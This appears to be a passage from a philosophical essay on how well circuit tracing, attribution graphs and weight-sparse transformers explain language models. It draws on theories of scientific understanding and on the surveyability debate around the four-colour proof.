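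Like LIME's linear model, the graph is a local approximation. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, with a good fit that gets worse farther away. The graph offers more than LIME because it includes intermediate steps. Applied to the Dallas prompt, LIME would probably list "capital" and "Dallas" as the important words whether Haiku identified Texas first or had memorised the answer, since the answer depends on those words in both cases. The graph distinguishes the two cases, and researchers can test the distinction by changing the "Texas" features. If LIME provides a limited kind of functional transparency, an attribution graph that passes such tests has a much better claim to providing it.

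### Why one path is not enough

Creel argues that being able to follow one path through a program doesn't make the program transparent. She is arguing against Humphreys and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. Some programs have a few paths that anyone can follow and many that nobody can. The easiest path might be one where the program fails immediately and prints an error message. If tracing one path were enough, a program's transparency would depend on how easy its simplest path happened to be.

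Requiring that people can follow every path would not be enough either. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can trace them all. To predict how a program will treat a new input, a person needs to know how the program's parts work together. Creel accepts that it is worth making single predictions transparent, as long as nobody mistakes this for transparency of the whole model.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected their case studies from those successes. They call these studies existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. In their study of rhyming couplets, they found features for a possible final word active before Haiku began the line in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder had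 missed the features in the other half or Haiku had not planned ahead.

Barez and colleagues liken circuit tracing to 1990s research that extracted finite state automata from an earlier type of neural network. A finite state automaton is a set of rules that specifies what to do next for every state and input, so someone who had an accurate one would know the network's algorithm. The Dallas graph describes only what happened on one sentence, so a reader has to infer any general rule from it.

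### From many runs to an algorithm

A defender of attribution graphs can reply that they are better evidence about the whole network than Creel's argument suggests. The nodes of an attribution graph are features, and the same features can appear in many graphs, whereas the values a programmer sees when tracing one path through a program may be no help in understanding the next path. A researcher who knows the feature for 6 plus 9 from an arithmetic problem can predict how replacing it will change the date the model gives for a journal article. By collecting graphs, researchers might learn what the network's parts do in general, as Creel asks.

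How well this works depends on how often features recur, and the evidence on that is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found less overlap across twelve prompts they wrote that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so their transcoder had no general "say during" feature. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features, which makes it harder to see that two graphs show the same mechanism.

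A second version of the reply does not require collecting graphs. The weight between two features along the residual stream depends only on the features' encoder and decoder weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call these global weights, and in principle the weights could give a map of the whole transcoder. The researchers took the features that are active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums and could interpret most of the connections. For example, the features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from those for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8. This is close to functional transparency for two-digit addition, at least as the transcoder performs it, because a person could use the map to predict how features will interact on sums they have not looked at.

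Outside such a narrow domain, the map is much harder to read. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by adjusting each weight according to how often the two features are active together:

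adjusted weight = global weight × average(source × target) ÷ average(target)

"Source" and "target" stand for the two features' activations. The adjustment makes the weights depend on which texts the researchers average over, which removes part of the appeal of global weights. It also hides some important connections. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together and their adjusted weight is zero. Haiku seems to rely on connections like this to determine whether it answers a question. Features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress features that would otherwise produce a reply that it can't answer.

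Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim for units and connections valid for all inputs, and that their graphs are valid only locally. Creel's argument therefore still holds for Haiku as a whole. But graphs can support a general claim when the range of inputs is clear and researchers have checked the features across it, as they have for addition. For capitals, they have a handful of graphs and five successful swaps, which make a two-step method plausible for similar questions but don't show when Haiku uses the shortcut instead.

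Even for addition, researchers who agree on much of the evidence can describe the algorithm differently, as with the small adding networks. Ameisen and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who had already described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics", and they add the connections between the heuristics. They also discuss Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from the way models represent numbers and found evidence of something like the clock algorithm, with separate calculations for different moduli. Ameisen and colleagues think their features largely show the same method at different levels of precision. Some features, such as those for numbers beginning with 95, do not fit that description.

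### Attention, open tools and other models

Frozen attention leaves a large gap in the record of a run. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", a prompt of the same kind as "Anna Velk phoned and Anna". The graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why a head attended there, which is what the theory of induction heads explains. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside the right date, but did not show how Haiku identified that date as correct.

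To fill the gap, they propose tracing attention scores back to pairs of features. A score is calculated from the streams at two positions, and each stream is largely a sum of features, so the score can be divided among pairs of features, one from each position. For "Aunt Sally", the pair consisting of "Aunt" at the current position and "after Aunt" at the position of "Sally" should account for most of the score. The graph would then include the explanation by induction heads, but it would be much more complex. With 235 active features at each position, one attention score has more than 55,000 pairs, and several heads may contribute. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey also covers attempts to train models with sparse attention from the start, which would leave fewer connections to trace.

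Other researchers can now make attribution graphs themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for models whose weights are public. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced it along with an online interface hosted by Neuronpedia. The library computes and displays graphs and lets users change feature values to see how the output changes. It requires a transcoder already trained for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, would take about 210 hours on a single high-end H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

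Ameisen and colleagues also traced addition in a smaller model with 18 layers and found the same structure as in Haiku, though less clearly. Open tools let people outside Anthropic look for this structure in other models and try prompts that nobody selected for their clarity. They can't do the same with Haiku because Anthropic has not published its weights. Anyone can explore the graphs that Anthropic chose to release, but only its researchers can change the "Texas" features and check whether Haiku still answers "Austin".

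## Replacement models: can an inaccurate explanation give understanding?

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the original network's MLPs. The replacement model copies the original imperfectly, so somebody could read the Dallas graph correctly and still be wrong about Haiku. Scientists often work with inaccurate models, and philosophers disagree about how true an explanation must be to give understanding. How their arguments apply to circuits depends on how inaccurate the replacement model is and whether the inaccuracies matter.

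### How closely the replacement matches

Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement model by itself, with attention working as usual, and found that its most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50 per cent of prompts. The original was their 18-layer research model, not Haiku. To exclude easy cases, they had kept only prompts where the original gave the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the replacement would probably match more often on unselected text. Errors build up during such a run because an error in one layer changes what every later layer receives.

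Other results vary with the prompts and with how much of the network researchers replace. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts from the narrow task it studies. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model's performance stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position.

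Two models can predict the same next token and differ internally, so researchers also measure reconstruction error, roughly the share of the variation in the MLPs' outputs that the transcoder fails to predict. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders had an error of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached 27 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

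The error in Qwen varied widely between layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the error was under 4 per cent in the last of the 36 layers but over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Letting the number vary between layers lowered the error in those middle layers by less than two percentage points. Middle layers tend to contain a model's more abstract features, so a transcoder may be least accurate where researchers would look for a step like "Texas".

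### How much of a graph is error

The corrected replacement model behind a graph matches the original model's output by design, so the match is not evidence of accuracy. The errors it corrects for appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A reader can see how much an error contributes to later features, but not what it represents or what caused it.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt. Suppose the Dallas graph had a single path, from the word "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" to the output "Austin". Suppose also that the last three each got 80 per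 cent of their input from the step before and 20 per cent from an error node. Then:

completeness score = 0.8

replacement score = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

In this invented case, the path accounts for most of what happens at each step but only about half of the answer. Real scores are often similar. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports somewhat higher scores for two small models.

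| Model | Source | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | Ameisen and colleagues (scores for one example graph) | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | *CLT-Forge* | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhuo and colleagues (best scores over 100 prompts) | 27% | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The teams used different prompts and settings, so the table should not be read as a ranking. It does show that reconstruction error predicts the other two scores poorly.

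Neither score accounts for frozen attention. A graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt could score 1 on both and still not explain why a head attended to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar gap in their graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence, and they suspect that it matters mainly by affecting attention.

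### What interventions confirm

The graphs are hypotheses about the original network, so Ameisen and colleagues tested them by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs put the effects in the right order. This is good evidence that a feature with a large influence in a graph usually matters in the network too.

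Another test applied the same changes to the original model and to the corrected replacement, then tracked the effects through later layers. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement got worse with every further layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged far more than their directions. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they seemed to do slightly worse on this test.

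Some successful interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers hold attention fixed and set the MLPs' outputs to values calculated with the transcoder's own weights, so if the graph has a direct edge from one feature to another, inhibiting the first will almost certainly weaken the second. The real test is whether the change has the predicted effects further on, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's output. By that standard, getting Haiku to answer "Sacramento" is much better evidence than weakening "Texas" by inhibiting "Dallas".

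Even in the successful swaps, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well outside their normal range to change an answer. They suspect this is because their features only partly capture the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that, even on the quarter of prompts where they found the method informative, their findings cover only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

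### Does the explanation have to be true?

Philosophers call understanding factive if it requires an explanation's central claims to be true, but few think every claim must be true. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart proposes a condition meant to suit most theories of understanding. It excludes only explanations that are completely false or don't fit the evidence at all. Philosophers disagree about which falsehoods are acceptable, and why. Suppose that experiments on Haiku have confirmed the path from "Dallas" to "Austin", and that the graph's replacement score is 0.51, as in the invented example.

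For Kvanvig, understanding requires the central claims to be true, but peripheral ones can be false, so a wrong label on a minor feature would not prevent understanding. The claim that Haiku represents Texas on the way to "Austin" is central and, given the experiments, probably true. But someone who takes the graph as an account of how Haiku gets its answer is missing half of that account. That is too much to count as peripheral, so on Kvanvig's view they don't yet understand how Haiku does it.

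Michael Strevens has a stricter requirement, that a correct explanation include the factors that make a difference. Physicists may explain Boyle's law by assuming that gas molecules never collide, which is false. Strevens takes the assumption to communicate that collisions make no difference to the law, which is true. Similarly, an explanation of the answer "Austin" could legitimately leave out the errors if they made no difference to that answer. Nobody has shown that they make no difference, and the low replacement score is a reason to suspect that they do.

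Khalifa identifies understanding with knowledge of a correct explanation, so he needs another account of why false models help. He and Emily Sullivan have argued that the false parts are conveniences that make a problem manageable, while the understanding comes from the truths people reach along the way. On this view, the replacement model would be useful for finding experiments to run on Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues used it to get the idea of exchanging "Texas" for "California". Haiku then answered "Sacramento", which is a fact about Haiku however badly the replacement model performs elsewhere. A person would understand only as much about Haiku as such experiments have established.

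Catherine Elgin thinks falsehoods can do more than this. She calls a model "true enough" if its departures from the truth are negligible for the purpose at hand. Such a model can make an important property easier to see by omitting complications. The Dallas graph is true enough for somebody who wants to know whether Haiku ever identifies the state before naming the capital, but not for somebody who wants to rule out any other influence on the answer, since the errors could contain one.

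Angela Potochnik is more permissive still. She holds that scientists may ignore factors that matter a great deal, as long as the model reveals a causal pattern that interests them. The pattern here is that changing the place represented inside Haiku changes the capital it names, and five swaps support it. This pattern would be just as real if the errors had a large effect on the answer.

De Regt departs furthest from requiring that explanations be true. In *Scientific understanding*, he argues that scientists often get understanding from models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional, so we must either drop the requirement of truth or accept that scientists may often not understand what they study. He drops the requirement and identifies understanding with the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. On this view, a person understands Haiku to the extent that the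 graph helps them predict what it will do. They could predict the results of the capital swaps fairly well, but would do less well on the arithmetic experiment, in which Haiku answered 91 instead of the expected 92.

These philosophers could all agree that a reader of the Dallas graph understands that Haiku can get to "Austin" by way of Texas. They would disagree about whether the reader understands why Haiku answered "Austin" on this occasion, and the stricter views seem right about that. The errors might carry a memorised association that would have produced "Austin" without the "Texas" features, and the swaps don't rule this out. If such an association exists, a reader who cites only the Texas path has found a real mechanism but is still wrong about why Haiku gave the answer.

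### Simplifying and losing information

A physicist who treats a gas as ideal chooses to ignore the size of the molecules and the forces between them. The assumption is false, but physicists know how much difference it makes and when it is unsafe, such as at very high pressure.

Some simplifications in circuit tracing come close to this. Pruning a graph typically removes about nine-tenths of its nodes but reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by only about 20 per cent. Anyone who doubts the result can restore the nodes and inspect them. Freezing attention is also deliberate, and it is harmless on some prompts but very damaging on others. Researchers know which part of the computation is missing, though, so they can investigate it separately.

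The transcoder's design simplifies the graph in a way that is harder to check. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each imitate one layer produced a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, which the shorter graph hides. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement also happens in the original network, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

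Error nodes differ in that nobody chose what they leave out. An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggests that their size doesn't show how much they matter either. They kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and trained a simple linear correction for the result. This reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, yet kept the model's next-token predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on behaviour, and some of what they miss may be equally unimportant.

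On other prompts, the errors fall in the part of the computation that researchers want to understand. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, for password-stealing malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see the features that led to the refusal but could not tell what had activated them.

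### Rationalization or idealization?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to any method that explains one model by building another. She argues that the second model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be the original. She recommends using models that people can understand directly wherever such models are accurate enough. This is practical for many loan decisions, but nobody has a simple model that writes as well as Haiku.

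Her criticism applies to circuit tracing even if her remedy doesn't. The interpretable replacement model gives the wrong token on many prompts. Researchers can make it match the original model perfectly on a single prompt, but only by adding error terms that nobody can interpret.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this kind of worry the rationalization objection. Its three premises are that explanation models compute a different function from the original model, that they represent the original imperfectly, and that a model with both faults probably doesn't give much understanding. He quotes other critics who call what people get from such models "ersatz understanding".

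Fleisher accepts that explanation models have both faults but rejects the third premise, because idealised scientific models have the same faults and still give understanding. His main example is LIME, whose simple linear model revealed that a classifier good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the pictures. Although the linear model works nothing like the classifier, someone who learns about the snow can predict that the classifier will probably mistake a husky in a snowy field for a wolf. Fleisher, following Potochnik, holds that this person has information about a causal pattern and can use it, which is enough for understanding.

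This is a good reply to the claim that surrogates can never give understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does. LIME helped here because the classifier did rely on snow, which one can check by changing the background of a picture. If the classifier had relied on the shape of the ears, LIME's explanation would have been misleading, and the comparison to the ideal gas would not have changed that.

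A transcoder has an advantage over LIME because it imitates the network layer by layer, so researchers can look for each intermediate step in the original. But an explanation based on a transcoder also involves many more claims that could be wrong, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that some transcoder features reflect the transcoder more than the network. In 13 open transcoders, about half of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons. These features tended to reappear when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start, and they responded to small changes in the input much as the original MLP did. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP in this way. Many of them still represented concepts that people could recognise, so a feature that is easy to label can be a poor basis for conclusions about the network.

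### What evidence would decide the matter

Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty helps in judging such cases. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon people want to understand with it. She argues that this, rather than a model's complexity or opacity, limits the understanding people can get from machine learning. For example, an opaque network that classifies skin lesions can add to doctors' understanding because medicine already has a great deal of evidence linking a lesion's appearance to disease.

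Sullivan writes about networks as models of the world, whereas a replacement model is a model of a network. Her question about how well evidence connects a model to its target still applies, and the answer can differ between parts of a graph. The swaps connect the "Texas" features to Haiku's answers fairly well, but there is no comparable evidence for the error nodes.

Researchers could reduce that uncertainty by inserting the error terms from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas run, leaving the "Texas" features unchanged. If Haiku still answered "Austin", the errors probably wouldn't carry much information about which state the question concerns, and ignoring them would be close to what Strevens allows. If the answer moved towards "Sacramento", the graph would be missing an important part of how Haiku identifies the state.

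Researchers could also repeat the swaps while letting attention respond and keeping features at strengths that occur in ordinary text. They could train a second transcoder from a different random start and check whether it produces the same path. If "Texas" also appeared in the new graph, the case for a two-step mechanism would be stronger, even though neither transcoder is accurate in every detail. Otherwise, the path would need much better support than it now has.

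These tests would have hardly any features to examine on the words that matter in the scrambled malware request. Researchers would first need a transcoder that can represent such text. Lindsey and colleagues conclude from gaps like this one that if their present methods found nothing wrong with a model, that should only slightly reduce the suspicion that it is dangerous, since there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

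## Circuits with hundreds of parts: can a person survey them?

An explanation can be accurate and still be too long for anyone to take in. Mathematicians ran into this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Philosophers then argued over whether something nobody could check by hand was a proof in the ordinary sense, and their argument led to a distinction that helps in judging large circuits.

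### A proof that nobody could check

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list, and that no map containing any of these arrangements can be the smallest. Their proof had more than a thousand cases, far too many to work through without a computer, while a failed proof from 1879 had needed only four. Appel and Haken later wrote that the proof's length and use of computers dismayed some mathematicians.

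*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 argument that people know the four-colour theorem from experience, much as they know a result in physics. On his account, proofs are traditionally convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but it isn't surveyable, because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians have to trust the computer instead, and that trust rests on experience with machines. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem means changing the concept of proof.

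Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. He argued that a good mathematician's complicated proof isn't a different kind of proof just because someone else can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that relying on a computer is partly empirical, but said that relying on calculations done by hand is too. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience, but thought a computer's report could be more trustworthy than a person's.

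Teller's reply also applies to circuits, since an explanation that nobody can follow may still be true. But people have to be able to follow an explanation to gain understanding from it.

### Checking the steps and grasping the whole

Secco and Pereira notice that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. They suggest using a distinction from Bassler's *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006). A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem.

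A person can partly understand a proof without checking it, or check some of it without understanding it. The outline of the four-colour proof above gives some idea of why the strategy works without checking any cases. Tymoczko admitted that a printout of all the calculations would be of little use to mathematicians. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, likewise start from the observation that verifying a proof is different from understanding it. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, describes a newer proof but still says that the theorem is "not yet fully understood".

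Lipton's notion of simulatability is similarly ambiguous. He describes it both as working through every calculation in a reasonable time, which is close to local surveyability, and as contemplating the entire model at once. Creel points out that these are different. In Bassler's terms, her objection to step-by-step tracing is that local surveyability doesn't guarantee global surveyability.

### How large are circuits?

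Circuit sizes are hard to compare because researchers have used very different units. Automated Circuit Discovery (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) treats whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes the method as starting with the full graph and repeatedly removing the least important connections. Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits use features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use single neurons and channels, and count each nonzero weight between them as an edge.

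| Circuit | One node is | Size | Behaviour retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues: completing a range of years in GPT-2 small | A head or MLP | 68 of about 32,000 edges | Depends on the cut-off for removing an edge |
| Marks and colleagues: sparse feature circuits | A feature | Thousands of nodes, hundreds of thousands of edges | Depends on the cut-off |
| Ameisen and colleagues: attribution graph before pruning | A feature at one token position | Up to millions of edges | All, if one counts the error nodes |
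| The same graph after pruning | A feature at one token position | Hundreds of nodes, tens of thousands of edges | About 80% of what the full graph explains |
| Gao and colleagues: closing a string | A neuron or channel | 12 nodes, 9 edges | Nearly perfect on the task |

The figures for sparse feature circuits come from Gao and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, so they are not a neutral count. The 68-edge circuit is also less simple than it looks, because one attention head in GPT-2 small contains nearly 200,000 weights. A diagram of a few dozen heads, like the one for indirect objects, therefore doesn't show most of the computation, which happens inside its nodes.

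Circuit size also depends on the search method. *Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* reports circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many edges as earlier methods found. Size depends too on how much of the output the circuit must reproduce. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the head of its output distribution (the most likely tokens). A researcher who wanted to reproduce only those tokens could therefore report a much smaller circuit than one who wanted to reproduce the whole distribution.

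Even so, the difference between nine edges and tens of thousands matters. At one minute per edge, a person would need about eight working weeks to check a pruned graph with 20,000 edges, and that graph describes only one prompt.

### A circuit small enough to follow

Gao and colleagues got such small circuits by forcing most of the weights to be zero while training small transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss.

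One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early MLP is active on both kinds of mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. Anyone can work through these steps on paper and see why they produce the right answer, so the circuit is both locally and globally surveyable. Interpreting each circuit of this kind still took the researchers about a day of work.

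A second circuit determines whether a list should end with "]" or, if it is inside another list, with "]]". One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Another head compares this average with a threshold. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
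|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]", wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", wrong |

Someone who simulated only the first two rows would do every calculation correctly and might never notice that the length of the list matters. This is Creel's objection on a very small scale. Gao and colleagues did notice, and they predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and confirmed them in the model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so they learned something from the circuit about models whose circuits they had not analyzed.

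*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. However, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A complete list of explained weights would greatly help with local surveyability, but a reader would still have to work out how the weights combine.

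Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. The researchers also expect the circuits for complicated behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even if everything goes well. Nine edges are enough to close a string with a quotation mark partly because the task is so easy.

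### What pruning can hide

For larger models, researchers make graphs readable by leaving parts out. When Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph, they have to choose how much a node or edge must influence the output to be kept, and this choice can change the explanation a reader draws from the graph.

Suppose a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and a graph shows the following influences on the answer. The numbers and the features for athletes are invented.

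| Features | How many | Influence of each | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| "say a sport" | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Various kinds of American athlete | 30 | 1% | 30% |

With a threshold of 5 per cent per feature, only the first two features remain. The model seems to identify Jordan, detect that the answer should be a sport, and retrieve the sport he played. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 per cent adds the 30 athlete features. The model now also seems to rely partly on a guess, since these features would promote "basketball" for many other athletes. Only this second explanation gives us a reason to expect mistakes about little-known baseball players.

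The smaller graph accounts for 70 per cent of the influence, and the part it leaves out is a single mechanism spread over many features. If the researchers had grouped the athlete features before pruning, the group would easily have passed the 5 per cent threshold. A mechanism can therefore disappear from a graph because the transcoder split it into small pieces.

The circuit for brackets shows how much a simplified diagram can omit. Gao and colleagues draw it with 7 nodes and 4 edges. But the channels it uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts they left out of the description have another 1,217. Many of these edges may have nothing to do with brackets. One omitted part, though, was an attention layer that amplifies the signal for nesting depth. The researchers removed it and scaled up the remaining signal to compensate.

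They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, because the removed part may also have been doing something else. To check, they replaced the layer's output with a multiple of the remaining signal, plus a constant, and ran the model on ordinary training text. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the output. The layer was therefore mostly, but not completely, redundant at that point in the network.

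### What grouping can hide

Pruned attribution graphs are still too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues also group features into "supernodes". In their graph for the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features affect the same later nodes, so treating them as one loses nothing important.

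On a prompt about digital cameras, the differences between those features might matter. A group is suitable only for a specific claim about a specific prompt. Labels can also oversimplify. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Including it is reasonable because it contributes to the answer, but a reader who sees only the label will not know that the feature has another role.

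Grouping features can also hide their effects. If one feature raises a later feature by 3 and another lowers it by 3, a group containing both seems to have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping features that affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none could produce all the groups they needed. A language model has since done better. It produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, according to *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*.

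*Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) adds a third kind of surveyability to Bassler's two. In this "mesoscopic" kind, a person grasps elementary steps in groups. Supernodes are meant to make this possible for circuits. When mathematicians group steps into a lemma, they prove the lemma, and anyone can then use it without going back over the steps. But nobody proves that the features in a supernode will behave as a unit. Researchers could test this by changing the features one at a time as well as together, which would take far more experiments than changing the whole group once.

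### Shorter proofs from better understanding

It would help to have a measure, independent of how someone drew the diagram, of how much of a network an explanation covers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof.

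Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Someone who knows this can predict that the task is harder for the network when the largest number is only slightly larger than the others. Given one 50 and three 49s, for example, the 50 gets only about 53 per cent of the attention.

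The simplest proof uses none of this and consists of running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. For example, with the input 50, 12, 30, 20, if the network is right whenever 50 and 20 appear with only 12s, and whenever they appear with only 30s, it must also be right about the mixture. The computer then needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

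Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, such as the claim that a number's attention score hardly depends on which number comes last. Where the explanation doesn't establish what the network does, the proof has to assume the worst case, so it guarantees a minimum accuracy.

| Proof | Computer operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
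| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers a person would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation is right. For the proof that tries every input, the estimate is about a billion, because each of the 16.8 million inputs has 64 output scores.

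The refinement in the last two rows separates a component's average effect from the small variations around it. This works because the researchers knew which components barely vary, and it doubles the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same length, and the guarantee tended to be better for networks that came closer to the simple rule about attention. Unlike a count of nodes, the method therefore accounts for faithfulness as well as simplicity.

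A proof's length means little without its guarantee, though, since anyone can prove in one line that accuracy is at least zero. The guarantee can also be poor when the explanation is good. When the researchers approximated several of the head's matrices separately, the actual errors were small, but the researchers could not explain why the errors didn't build up. They had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger networks. They also could not shorten the copying part of the proof by much, and report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

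A proof can also be short in this sense without being surveyable. Two million operations are very few for a computer, but nobody will check them by hand. A person can read the general argument that the calculation gives a valid guarantee, much as a mathematician can read Appel and Haken's strategy without checking the cases. The measure therefore tracks how much work the explanation saves, not whether anybody has understood it.

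### Understanding as compression

On Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, a person understands something when they have compressed information about it into a small core that they can use to generate the information they need. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a very good core for Gross and colleagues' networks, since it gives the right answer for almost all of the 16.8 million inputs. Somebody who had memorised all the answers would have the same information but would not have compressed it.

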